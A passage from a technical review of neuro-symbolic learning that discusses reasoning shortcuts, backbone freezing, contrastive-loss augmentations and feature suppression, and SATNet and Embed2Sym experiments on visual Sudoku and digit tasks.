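The choice between freezing and fine-tuning the backbone affects $\mathcal{A}$, the set of learnable remappings in the formula for counting shortcuts. Every extractor available with a frozen backbone is also available with partial fine-tuning, and every one of those is available with full fine-tuning. Freezing can therefore reduce the number of remappings that fit the labels, but cannot increase it.

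The XOR task shows how this can help. Suppose a frozen backbone places each picture of two bits at a corner of a square, with the first bit as the horizontal coordinate and the second as the vertical one, and a separate linear classifier predicts each concept. A straight line can produce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no patterns on the four corners, all except XOR and its opposite, which group diagonally opposite corners together. This leaves 12 of the 16 remappings that fit the labels. One of these is the correct mapping, so the number of shortcuts falls from 15 to 11. The four that disappear all put the answer, or its opposite, into one concept and hold the other constant, so the network solves the task before the rules apply. The three swaps survive, because a linear classifier can predict the opposite of a bit as easily as the bit itself.

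However, real backbones have hundreds of feature dimensions, so four clusters need not lie in a plane. If their centres form a tetrahedron, a flat boundary can separate any group of clusters from the rest, and all 16 patterns and all 15 shortcuts are possible again. Freezing the backbone always shrinks the set of extractors, because the head cannot use distinctions that the features lack or encode in a way too complicated for it. But freezing removes shortcuts only if the layout of the features rules out the wrong classifiers.

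Freezing the backbone can also make the correct solution unlearnable. If the backbone gives pedestrians and cyclists the same features, no head can separate them, so the identity is no longer a learnable remapping. The formula then no longer applies, because it subtracts 1 for the identity, and any learnable remapping that fits the labels is a shortcut.

Under full fine-tuning, pretraining doesn't change the number of shortcuts, because the architecture can express the same extractors whether training starts from DINOv3 or from random weights. It does change the starting point. Gradient descent often settles on a solution near where it began, so starting with features that already separate pedestrians from red lights may lead to the intended concepts. Xu's digit models already suggested that the path of training matters. But the theorems that guarantee correct concepts when the shortcut count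 is zero don't account for that path, and the label loss doesn't pull a model back from a shortcut once it has reached one.

| Attachment | What training changes | Number of shortcuts, compared with random initial weights | What pretraining contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, linear head | The head | Lower or equal | Fixed features |
| Partial fine-tuning | The head and some later layers or adapters | Lower or equal, but never below the frozen case | Fixed early layers, and a starting point for the rest |
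| Full fine-tuning | Everything | Equal | A starting point |

A small family of extractors also needs less data. Marconato and colleagues describe a learnability result for predictors that read every object in the input with the same network. It requires that inputs made of one repeated value get a different label for each value, so two 3s and two 4s cannot share a label. Addition meets this condition, but XOR does not. When the condition holds, a low label error implies a low concept error, and the number of examples needed rises with the Natarajan dimension, a measure of how many different classifiers the family contains. For a linear head, this dimension grows roughly with the number of features times the number of concept values, or about 7,700 for ten digits and the 768 features of a ViT-B/16. For a fully trainable network, it grows with the number of weights, and a ViT-B/16 has 86 million.

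### How far concepts can lag behind labels

Counting treats a shortcut as either possible or impossible, but Yang and colleagues measured how bad one can be. They defined the shortcut risk, $R_s$, as the concept risk minus the label loss on the training set. The concept risk is the average of $-\ln p(g \mid x)$ over images $x$ with true concept vectors $g$. Suppose an extractor gives a probability of 0.6 to the true vector, 0.3 to other vectors that fit the label, and 0.1 to vectors that contradict it. The label loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and the concept loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51, so the shortcut risk is 0.41, calculated from the unrounded losses.

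The gap depends on how much the labels reveal about the concepts. Yang and colleagues define the complexity of the rules as the average number of concept vectors that an example's label excludes. This equals $C - \bar n$, where $C$ is the number of possible vectors and $\bar n$ is the average number that fit the label. In the simplified driving task, where three of the four vectors fit "stop", $\bar n$ is 2 if half the images have each label, so the complexity is also 2. The complexity is highest, at $C - 1$, when every label fits only one vector.

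Below that maximum, the gap has no upper limit if the extractor is unrestricted. In the driving task, for example, an extractor can answer every "stop" image with a wrong vector that also means "stop", which gives it a label loss of zero. If it leaves a probability of one in a million for the true vector, the concept loss is 13.8 on those images and 6.9 averaged over all images, and it grows without limit as that probability goes to zero. This unbounded growth is partly a property of the logarithm, because the extractor still gets the concepts right on the half of the images labelled "go". The theorem also shows only that such an extractor exists, not that training finds it.

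Yang and colleagues then restricted the family of extractors. Their pre-training assumption is that, for every image, the extractor gives each wrong concept vector a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The true vector then has a probability of at least $1 - (C-1)\varepsilon$, and the expected gap satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R_s] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \bar n \;+\; \gamma_\varepsilon, \qquad \gamma_\varepsilon = \frac{(C-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{2(C-1)\,\varepsilon^2 - 4(C-1)\,\varepsilon + 2}$$

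The term with $\bar n$ measures the ambiguity that the rules leave, and it is zero when each label fits only one concept vector. The term $\gamma_\varepsilon$ measures how imperfect the pretrained extractor is, and it goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

The proof starts from the probability of the label, which is the sum of the probabilities of the vectors that fit it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the square root of the number of fitting vectors times the square root of the sum of all squared probabilities. Taking logarithms and averaging turns the first factor into $\tfrac12 \ln \bar n$. By the pre-training assumption, the squared probabilities add up to at most $p(g \mid x)^2 + (C-1)\varepsilon^2$. The term with $p(g \mid x)$ gives the concept risk, and the rest gives $\gamma_\varepsilon$.

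In the driving task with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the ambiguity term is 0.347 and $\gamma_\varepsilon$ is 0.005, so the theorem limits the gap to about 0.35. The assumption alone gives a tighter limit. If the true vector always has a probability of at least 0.85, the concept risk is at most −ln 0.85 = 0.16, and the gap cannot be larger than the concept risk. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this limit goes to zero while the theorem's stays at about 0.35. For a good pretrained extractor, the guarantee therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption.

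For a finite training set of $N$ examples, the bound has additional terms:

$$R_s \le \tfrac12 \ln\!\Big(\hat n + (C-1)\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln (2/\delta_1)}{2N}}\Big) + 3B_\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln (2/\delta_2)}{2N}} + 2\hat{\mathfrak{R}}(\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon) + \gamma_\varepsilon$$

The bound holds with probability at least $(1-\delta_1)(1-\delta_2)$. $\hat n$ is the average number of fitting vectors in the training set, and the square root added to it allows for the chance that the sample is more or less ambiguous than the task. $B_\varepsilon = -\ln(1-(C-1)\varepsilon)$ is the largest label loss that the assumption permits, and the term containing it accounts for the difference between the training loss and the true loss. $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}(\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon)$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family of extractors can fit random noise. It cannot be larger for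 a linear head on frozen features than for the whole network.

Yang and colleagues' digit experiments used six training sets of 30,000 examples, with $\hat n$ between 7.40 and 8.80. With 100 possible digit pairs and both $\delta$s at 0.05, correcting for sampling raises the ambiguity term of the easiest set only from 1.00 to 1.05. Before this correction, the term varies between 1.00 and 1.09 across the six sets, a range so small that it can hardly be used to predict how much worse the concepts get from one set to the next.

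The bound gives only limited support for general-purpose backbones. Yang and colleagues' assumption concerns the concept probabilities of a model pretrained on annotated data. A detector trained on boxes for the same concepts might come close to meeting it, but a DINOv3 backbone with a new head doesn't, because the head can still learn to label every pedestrian a red light, giving a wrong vector a probability near 1. The assumption must also hold for the final model, so fine-tuning can break it even if the initial model satisfied it. It must hold for every image too, which is demanding. The pretrained network in Yang and colleagues' digit experiments classified only 38.24% of test digits correctly. Any benefit from pretraining there is practical evidence for it, but the theorem doesn't explain that benefit.

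In a later analysis, *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning*, He and Li (2025) make no such assumption. They treat the possible concept assignments as solutions to a constraint problem and prove that a task is learnable exactly when there is only one solution. If there are several, the concept error with unlimited data depends on how much they disagree. For a frozen backbone, this suggests that excluding a few wrong assignments may achieve little if the remaining ones still disagree about most images.

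### Features that cluster by the concepts in the rules

The case for general-purpose features therefore rests on an assumption about their geometry. *Right for the Right Reasons*, the work on prototypes, states it exactly. Let $m_1, m_2, \dots$ be the centres of the clusters, one for each concept value. For every image $x$ whose true value is $g$,

$$\arg\min_j \lVert \phi(x) - m_j \rVert^2 = \sigma(g)$$

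where $\sigma$ is a one-to-one renaming of the values. All images with the same concept value must lie nearest to the same centre, and images with different values must lie nearest to different centres. The centre may still carry the wrong name. *Right for the Right Reasons* makes this assumption about features that it trains with a few labelled examples, while the case for off-the-shelf backbones extends it to features that nobody has trained for the task.

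The clustering assumption is more plausible for some concepts than for others. In BDD-OIA, it is reasonable for much of the stopping rule but doubtful for the turning rules. The stopping rule uses people, cars, riders and red lights, which captions name and annotators draw boxes around. Other rules use "road clear", "follow", "left obstacle" and "left solid line". The car may turn left if there is a left lane, a green light for it or traffic to follow, and nothing that forbids the turn, such as a solid line on the left. A detector may find every traffic light without identifying which lane each one governs, and few people would mention the line on the left when describing a street.

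As with contrastive features, the head can still merge or misname perfect clusters. Suppose the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is even, the data include all pairs, one network reads both digits, and the backbone puts the ten digits into ten clean clusters. The network fits the labels if it keeps the parity of every digit or reverses all of them. Each digit then has five possible outputs, so $2 \times 5^{10}$, or about 19.5 million, ways of naming the clusters fit the labels, and only one is right. Many of them merge clusters. Good features make the intended concepts easy to find, but a head that lumps all the even digits together is no harder to learn than one that tells them apart.

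Clusters still have to be matched to names. A detector already has class names. An image-text model has a text encoder, so developers can initialize the head's weights to the vectors for phrases like "a photo of a pedestrian". Training then starts close to the intended meaning if the model represents the phrase accurately. DINO features have no names attached, so either the rules must allow only the correct assignment of names to clusters, or someone has to label a few images.

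## Whether augmentations preserve the concepts in the rules

Marconato and colleagues recommend contrastive losses on the condition that the augmentations change an image without changing its concepts. Rotating a handwritten digit, for example, can produce a different digit and so add noise to the training. How hard the condition is to meet depends on the concepts in the rules, and it is much harder for street scenes than for digits.

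The loss rewards equal outputs for both views of an image, so training makes the output invariant to whatever the augmentations vary. This is useful for a digit's position on the page, since no rule depends on it. But if the augmentations vary a property that the rules do depend on, training merges different concept values, which is the kind of collapse the loss is meant to prevent.

### Rotation, colour and cropping

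A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. Suppose the augmentation rotates each view by 180 degrees with probability ½, the ten digits are equally common, and the loss compares concept outputs at a temperature of 0.5 with many negatives. An extractor that labels each view by how it looks gives the two views of a 6 different outputs half of the time, and its loss is −1.31. An extractor that outputs 6 for both 6s and 9s has a loss of −1.44, so the contrastive term favours merging the two digits. The same calculation shows that merging has the lower loss once the augmentation rotates more than about 9% of the views.

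The label loss can prevent the model from merging 6 and 9. With a weight of 0.1 on the contrastive term, merging them lowers the total loss by only 0.013, which a label loss that depends on telling them apart would easily outweigh. Merging does damage when the rules and the data don't determine which digit is which, and that is also when the contrastive term is most needed. For digits, a simple solution is to limit rotations to a few degrees.

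Colour is a harder case. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder trained without colour changes can match them by colour alone and learn little about the objects. But the driving rules depend on the colour of a traffic light. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses typical settings, in which each view has an 80% chance of a colour change, with a hue shift of up to a tenth of the colour circle, and a 20% chance of turning grey. The hue shift is at most 36 degrees, which can make a red light look amber but can't turn it green, 120 degrees away. Turning grey removes the colour, and it affects at least one view in 36% of the positive pairs. The encoder could still use the position of the lit lamp, though a distant traffic light may cover only a few pixels.

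Random crops can remove the object. If each crop of a street scene contains the pedestrian with probability 0.6, then 48% of the positive pairs show the pedestrian in only one of the two views. The loss favours an extractor that gives the same output for both views, for example by relying on the pavement and shop fronts that the crops share. Mirroring, another standard augmentation, swaps left and right. In BDD-OIA it turns a solid line on the left into one on the right, and the two lines forbid different turns.

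Xiao and colleagues measured how much information an augmentation removes. They trained MoCo, a contrastive method, on about 125,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes. They then froze the network and fitted linear probes to name the object and to identify which of four angles a picture had been rotated to. Adding random rotation to the augmentations lowered accuracy on the angles from 61.1% to 43.3%, where guessing gives 25%, and accuracy on the objects from 81.0% to 79.4%. Rotating both views by the same angle hardly helped, giving 45.5% on the angles and 78.1% on the objects.

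The probes used the backbone features, while the loss was applied to the output of a projection head above them, which may be why the features retained some of the information. A loss on the concept outputs lacks this separation, because the rules use the same vector that the loss makes invariant.

### Easy features that crowd out the concept

Even if the augmentations leave a concept intact, the encoder may not learn it. Several features of an image can each be enough to recognise its second view, and the encoder may learn only the easiest one, a problem called feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, studied it using images in which they controlled the competing features.

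One experiment used images of two handwritten digits on a 112 × 112 pixel canvas. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. A network was trained with SimCLR, or with class labels for comparison, and a linear probe was fitted for each digit size. The table gives the accuracy on the digit whose size was fixed.

| Width of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
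|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 74.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

Accuracy on the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout. At the higher temperature, when the larger digit was three times as wide as the smaller one, the smaller digit's features were barely better than those of an untrained network. A distant pedestrian beside a lorry is in a similar position. Training with labels avoided the problem, but the labels were the digits' identities, so the experiment doesn't show that labels derived from rules would do the same.

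Chen, Luo and Li also pasted copies of a handwritten digit onto ImageNet photographs. Using more distinct digit images made the learned features better for recognising digits and worse for recognising the photographed objects. In another test they added channels of random bits that stayed the same in both views, and a few bits were enough to stop SimCLR from learning the content of the picture.

A batch of 256 images needs only eight bits to give each image its own code. Once an easy feature supplies those bits, the loss is close to its minimum, and further training does little to make the network learn anything else. Larger batches barely help, because the batch must double for each additional bit. The random bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input. Reconstruction is a more cumbersome remedy for collapse, but it may therefore be less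 prone to this problem. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of their images are not realistic.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that an encoder can ignore some features of an image and still minimise the contrastive loss, so the problem is not just poor optimisation. Suppose that images have several independent features, such as colour and shape, each spread evenly over a sphere like the one on which the encoder places its outputs. An encoder that outputs only the colour gives both views of an image the same vector and spreads the images evenly, so it reaches the lowest possible loss. An encoder that outputs only the shape reaches the same minimum, so the loss doesn't determine which feature the encoder keeps.

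They then trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of images that vary in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture, so the loss is an unreliable guide for choosing between models. Lowering the temperature reduced errors on shape and texture but increased them on colour. A rule such as "both objects have the same shape" may therefore depend on a feature that an encoder with a low contrastive loss lacks.

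To reduce the trade-off, Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification. It computes the loss a second time after lowering the similarity of the positive pair and raising the similarity to every negative by a fixed amount, then trains on the average of the two losses. In the earlier batch with a 2, a 4 and a 5, a shift of 0.1 raises the loss for the 2 from 0.41 to 0.56, so finding further differences can reduce the loss more. The method improved all three features on Trifeature at every temperature they tried. On 100 ImageNet classes the gain was small, from 80.4% to 81.1%.

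Researchers still report the effect and propose remedies for it. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports that when SimCLR was trained on small photographs, each with its own watermark in the corner, the loss quickly fell to almost zero. A timestamp in dashcam footage might have the same effect. *CytoNet* (2025) gives an example without planted features, in which SimCLR mostly matched patches of brain tissue images by blood vessels and tissue shape, and often not by brain area. That analysis shows only four reference patches, so it illustrates the effect more than it measures it.

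Proposed remedies include learning in stages that each add new features (*Learning the Unlearned*, 2024) and treating contrastive learning as a dimension reduction problem (*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, 2026). *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) mentions another, which draws an image's negatives from its own cluster. That forces the encoder to find finer differences, but images in one cluster may well share the same concept, which is a problem when the goal is to learn concepts.

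### Negatives that show the same concept

In a batch of 256 images of ten equally common digits, an average of 25.5 of the other 255 images show the same digit as the anchor, the image whose second view the model must find. The loss pushes these false negatives away from the anchor along with the images of other digits. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) calls this class collision and notes that it also occurs without labels.

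False negatives also receive a disproportionate share of the push. Robinson and colleagues derive that the push on each negative is proportional to its term in the denominator of the loss, so it is strongest for the negatives most similar to the anchor. Suppose the extractor reads every digit correctly, and $k$ of the $N-1$ other images show the anchor's digit. Their share of the total push is

$$\frac{k\,e^{1/\tau}}{k\,e^{1/\tau} + (N-1-k)}$$

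With $k = 25.5$ and $N = 256$, this is 45% at a temperature of 0.5 and more than 99.9% at 0.1. Lowering the temperature therefore makes false negatives worse, although it reduced feature suppression in the experiment with two digits.

The effect of the contrastive loss depends on where the developer applies it. On the features, it pushes images of 7s apart and weakens the clusters that a simple concept classifier needs. On a concept layer with ten values, at a temperature of 0.5, the extractor can't lower the loss by abandoning the digits, but any other division of the images into ten equal groups, such as by slant, gives the same loss.

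At a temperature of 0.1, the contrastive loss can be lower for an extractor that is unsure of every digit than for one that is certain. Ten certain outputs give a loss of −2.30, while the 45 possible half-and-half outputs, such as "half 7, half 2", give −3.70 if each is equally common, because they separate the images into more groups.

Street scenes contain even more false negatives, because their concepts are mostly binary and often absent. If 10% of images show a pedestrian and 30% show a red light, independently, then on average 121 of the 255 other images match the anchor on both concepts.

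*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives a reason why contrastive learning nevertheless groups images by class. Crops of two different cars can look almost the same, for example when both show a wheel. Training matches each crop to the rest of its own car, which draws the two cars together even though training also pushes different images apart. This only works if the augmentations are strong enough to make the views overlap. Shifting a digit by a few pixels won't make one person's 7 look like another's. Crops tight enough to make two street scenes look alike, however, will often cut out the pedestrian. Overlap can also join images from different classes, as when a rotated 6 matches a 9.

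### Single objects in a whole scene

Rules about a scene usually concern its individual objects, but a standard contrastive loss compares whole images. Many scenes differ in several ways, so an extractor that ignores pedestrians can still distinguish most of them by their lights, lanes and cars. The loss therefore does little to make the extractor learn any single concept. It also doesn't determine which object a concept belongs to. An extractor that always reports a red cube and a blue ball in the wrong order still gives both views of a picture the same output and different pictures different outputs.

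Another result by Chen, Luo and Li suggests that a whole-image loss can still produce useful features for several objects. They trained SimCLR on canvases with up to 16 digits of equal size and tested it on single digits. Accuracy was 98.9% after training with either one digit or eight randomly placed digits per canvas, and 96.4% with 16. The features therefore encoded the digits, at least when none dominated the others, but reading them out required a linear probe trained with digit labels.

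Developers could instead cut out each object and augment it separately, so that a positive pair shows the same pedestrian twice. Like disentanglement, this requires bounding boxes or a detector, and the loss can't use any pedestrian the detector misses. Cutting out an object also removes its surroundings, but "left obstacle" depends on where the object is relative to the car. If the detector already classifies people and traffic lights, its class labels provide much of what the contrastive loss was meant to add.

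### Adapting the method to the concepts

The simplest response is to choose augmentations that suit the concepts: small shifts and rotations for digits, no hue changes or greying for traffic lights, and no mirroring where the rules distinguish left from right. Sansone and Manhaeve did this to a limited extent in their work on GEDI. They turned off horizontal flips for handwritten digits under an addition rule but left them on for CIFAR photographs. For the digits, they kept random crops and added noise ten times as strong as for the photographs.

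That addition task provides little evidence about whether the choice mattered. Each example has three digit images, and the third shows the sum of the first two. *Unifying Self-Supervised Clustering and Energy-Based Models* reports that a network trained on the rule alone tends to classify every digit as 0. In *GEDI* (2022), an earlier version of the work, DeepProbLog failed to classify the digits at all.

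If one network reads every digit, a remapping $\alpha$ that fits the data must satisfy $\alpha(a) + \alpha(b) = \alpha(a+b)$. Then $\alpha(n) = n\,\alpha(1)$, and since $\alpha(9)$ can't exceed 9, $\alpha(1)$ must be 0 or 1. The only shortcut is therefore to read every digit as 0, and any training term that rewards the use of several values rules it out. Augmentations would matter more in a task whose rules allow many partial collapses.

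Another response is to filter the negatives. Supervised contrastive learning, as *ActiveAugment* (2026) describes it, treats images with the same class label as positives. This would be a mistake when the labels come from rules, because a scene with a pedestrian and one with a red light share the label "stop", and the loss would pull their representations together despite their different concepts.

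Filtering out every negative that shares the anchor's label would leave only genuine negatives, since examples with different labels must have different concepts. But the contrastive term would then exclude no shortcut that the label loss allows. Suppose the label is whether a digit is even. The filter removes pairs of a 2 and an 8, which the label loss doesn't separate, and keeps pairs of a 2 and a 3, which the label loss already separates.

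Developers can also filter negatives by similarity. *RzenEmbed* (2025), which concerns searching text and images, drops a negative from the loss if its similarity to the positive exceeds a threshold. *SCCL-DT* (2026) uses adaptive thresholds to mask suspected false negatives among chest X-rays and their reports. If a neuro-symbolic model's extractor already gives 3s and 5s the same output, they look like false negatives, and the filter would remove the pairs that could teach the extractor to separate them. Neither method was designed for logical rules, and no published work appears to test such filters with them.

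A third approach keeps what the augmentations vary in a separate part of the representation. Xiao and colleagues built one embedding space that is invariant to all augmentations and several others that each stay sensitive to one augmentation. To train the colour-sensitive space, for example, they gave the two views of a positive pair the same colour change but different rotations, and treated views of the same image with other colour changes as negatives. With rotation as the separated augmentation, the backbone reached 80.2% on objects and 65.2% on the angles, compared with 43.3% on the angles for ordinary MoCo with rotation.

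On a dataset of 1,010 species, a version that also combined the embeddings scored 46.1%, compared with 36.2% for standard MoCo. Much of that gain came from the additional augmentations and larger heads. When Xiao and colleagues gave MoCo the same augmentations and multiple heads, it scored 43.4%, compared with 45.9% for their version.

Recent work pursues the same goal through equivariance, where a representation changes predictably when the image does. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) splits the features into two parts. One part is invariant, and a decoder must reconstruct intermediate stages of a transformation from the other. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) trains an invariant and an equivariant embedding and predicts the equivariant one from the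 augmentation's parameters. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) moves the equivariance objective to an intermediate layer, which improved ImageNet classification and brought larger gains when a detector used the frozen features.

A neuro-symbolic predictor could use such a split by reading "red light" from the colour-sensitive part and "pedestrian" from the invariant part, but no published work seems to have tested this with logical rules. The method of Xiao and colleagues would also need to be extended for driving, because it has no separate spaces for crops, which can remove pedestrians, or for mirroring, which swaps left and right.

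## Tests on digit and puzzle tasks

The arguments for and against contrastive losses mostly concern representation learning on its own, so experiments are needed to test whether these losses help when learning is combined with rules. Handwritten digits are convenient for such experiments because researchers know every concept value and can score the concepts directly. The longest series of these experiments uses Sudoku, and it began with a result that turned out to depend on concept labels.

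### Visual Sudoku and the leaked labels

In 2019 Wang and colleagues introduced SATNet, a neural network layer that learns logical rules from examples. The layer solves a continuous approximation of MAXSAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. Because the approximation is continuous, training can adjust the clauses by gradient descent. A model with a SATNet layer has to learn its rules along with the concepts, whereas a neuro-symbolic predictor has fixed rules.

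The best-known test was visual Sudoku. Each puzzle consists of 81 images of handwritten digits, with a 0 for every empty cell. A convolutional network reads the images and the SATNet layer fills in the board. Wang and colleagues trained on 9,000 puzzles and tested on 1,000, with an average of 36.2 given digits. The layer solved 98.3% of the test boards when it received the digits as symbols. From images it solved 63.2%, while conventional networks solved none. Wang and colleagues put the ceiling for the image version at 74.8%, the chance that a digit reader with 99.2% accuracy gets all 36.2 given digits right. The model seemed to have learned both the digits and the rules of Sudoku from solved boards.

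Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, traced the result to a leak in the published code. The loss compared all 81 cells with the solved board, including the cells the puzzle already gave. This is harmless when the inputs are symbols, because the layer copies the given digits to its output, where they match the labels. When the inputs are images, the layer copies the network's guesses, so the loss trains the network on the correct digit for each image. Across the 9,000 puzzles, this provides concept supervision in the form of about 326,000 digit labels.

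Chang and colleagues reran the experiment with ten random seeds, then masked the given cells in the output to stop the leak. The table shows the share of test boards solved.

| | Digits as symbols | Digits as images |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 97.6% | 11.9% |
| Given cells masked | 97.6% | 0.0% |

The 11.9% is an average over ten very uneven runs. Eight failed completely despite the leaked labels, and the other two solved 93.2% and 91.7% of the training boards. In those two, the network learned to classify digits before the SATNet layer began to solve puzzles. Later work traced the instability to a bug in the code and to the way the model returned its predictions for the given cells. A small correction removed the instability but did not help with the masked version, which still solved no puzzles.

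Marconato and colleagues list this study among the early observations of reasoning shortcuts, but the masked SATNet got the labels wrong even on its training boards, so it had not learned a shortcut. Sudoku also leaves little room for shortcuts if the rules are correct. Suppose a digit reader calls every 1 a 2 and every 2 a 1. The solver then swaps 1s and 2s in the empty cells too, and its answers there don't match the labels. Visual Sudoku therefore tests whether pretraining helps a model find the intended concepts, but it is a much weaker test of whether pretraining rules out wrong concepts that fit the labels.

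Chang and colleagues also built a much easier task, in which a network sorts a digit image into one of ten intermediate symbols and SATNet must learn a one-to-one mapping from these to ten outputs. All 3,628,800 ways of assigning the symbols to digits are acceptable, since the SATNet layer can learn to map any of them to the correct outputs. Even so, some configurations did no better than chance. Accuracy reached 99% after Chang and colleagues adjusted the optimiser, architecture and learning rates, in particular by making the digit network learn more slowly than the SATNet layer. They used no pretraining, so at least some of SATNet's trouble with symbols was ordinary difficulty in training.

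### Clusters first, names later

Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, addressed the harder version of visual Sudoku, in which the training labels cover only the empty cells. They grouped the digit images before training on any puzzle, then worked out which digit each group represented.

Topan and colleagues grouped the images with InfoGAN, which trains one network to generate images from random numbers and another to tell the generated images from real ones. InfoGAN also maximises the information that a generated image carries about a few of those numbers, so that they come to control visible properties. On handwritten digits, these properties include thickness, slant and, most usefully, the shape of the digit. The researchers sorted the images into nine clusters this way and trained a smaller network to assign images to the same clusters. InfoGAN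 is not a contrastive method, so the study supports label-free pretraining in general more than contrastive losses.

The clusters have no names at this point. To find them, Topan and colleagues froze the digit reader and trained the SATNet layer on cluster numbers instead of digits. This works because the clauses for Sudoku hold under any consistent renaming. They then compared the layer's output for each cluster $i$ with the solution for each digit $j$:

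$$\hat P_{ij} = \exp\big[-\mathrm{BCE}(y_j, \hat y_i)\big]$$

Here $\hat y_i$ gives, for each cell, the probability that the layer puts cluster $i$ there, and $y_j$ is 1 in the cells where the solution has digit $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the average of −log of the probability given to the right answer, so the score $\hat P_{ij}$ is the geometric mean of those probabilities and equals 1 only for a perfect match.

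In an invented example with four cells, the layer gives cluster 3 the probabilities 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The solution has 7s only in the first and last cells and a 2 only in the second. The match with 7 is (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7)^¼ = 0.82, and the match with 2 is (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3)^¼ = 0.27, so cluster 3 probably contains the 7s.

The Symbol Grounding Loss rewards the layer for making every cluster match some digit well:

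$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SG}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_j \hat P_{ij}$$

where $K = 9$ is the number of digits. In practice Topan and colleagues replaced the maximum with a smoother function, because the maximum made training difficult. Once the scores pointed clearly to one digit per cluster, they fixed the names, returned to the ordinary loss and let the digit reader train again. The layer didn't have to be good at Sudoku by then. It had filled in only 22.3% of cells correctly, about twice the rate of guessing, and that was enough to identify the clusters.

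| Model | Labels for the given digits | Boards solved | Given digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SATNet | Yes | 66.5% | 99.0% |
| Original SATNet | No | 0% | 11.6% |
| With label-free pretraining | No | 64.8% | 98.9% |

The 64.8% includes an optional last step, which adds a small correcting layer in front of SATNet. Without this layer the figure was 62.8%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. In both cases, the pretrained model read nearly 99% of the given digits correctly without any labels for them.

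However, the method depends heavily on accurate clusters. Topan and colleagues stopped InfoGAN at different stages and found that the rest of the method failed when clustering accuracy fell below roughly 88%. Four of ten complete InfoGAN runs ended below that level, and the 64.8% result came from clusterings that were about 95.6% accurate. The method also needs exactly one cluster per digit. If the algorithm put upright and slanted 7s in separate clusters, the loss could not assign both the same label.

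In Sudoku, a developer would notice a bad clustering because the boards would come out wrong. When Topan and colleagues changed one given digit on each test board, the share solved by a SATNet that received symbols dropped from 96.6% to 3.2% at best. In a task with many shortcuts, a bad clustering can still produce correct answers, so a developer could miss it.

Later results make the Sudoku success look more fragile. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) reports that the improved SATNet solved no boards when trained on a harder set of visual puzzles. The paper's own model, a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, solved 93.5% of the boards in SATNet's original visual dataset. This is well above the supposed ceiling of 74.8%, so the model must have used the rest of the board to make up for misread digits. A different architecture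 can apparently ground the digits in Sudoku without clustering the images first, which makes pretraining look less necessary.

### Naming clusters by logic

Embed2Sym, which Aspis and colleagues proposed in 2022, also forms clusters before naming them, but it gets the clusters from the task's own labels. *A-NeSI* (2022), which compares several methods for adding handwritten numbers, describes the procedure. Without using any rules, one network turns each digit image into an embedding, a vector of features, and another predicts the sum from the embeddings. A clustering algorithm then groups the embeddings, and a symbolic reasoner assigns a digit to each cluster by checking possible assignments against the known sums.

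This design avoids passing gradients through logic. Its weakness is that the embeddings only have to separate digits that the labels distinguish. Predicting sums requires many such distinctions, since replacing a 2 with an 8 changes the total. If the label were only the parity of the sum, two clusters would be enough, and no logic program could recover the ten digits from them.

Pretrained features could help a model tell symbols apart. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2024) compared Embed2Sym with a variant that starts from pretrained image features. The variant produced cleaner clusters in digit arithmetic. The difference was larger in Follow Suit, a card game in which the highest card in the suit of the first card wins. Embed2Sym trained from scratch failed to separate the playing cards into 52 clusters, but the variant succeeded.

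Both variants still had difficulty naming the clusters. There are about 8 × 10⁶⁷ ways to assign 52 names to 52 clusters, and the experimenters stopped the search after 60 seconds and took the best assignment so far. A longer search could not have identified the suits from the outcomes, because swapping hearts and spades throughout the deck doesn't change who wins any trick. All 24 ways of naming the four suits therefore fit the outcomes equally well. The features prevented collapse here but did not rule out the swaps that the rules allow.

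### A contrastive loss when the rules are learned

Unlike SATNet and Embed2Sym, *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, by Bortolotti and colleagues, used a contrastive loss, mostly with models that learn the rules as well as the concepts. Its main digit task is to predict whether the sum of two digits is even or odd. The data include every pair of digits, and one network reads both digits.

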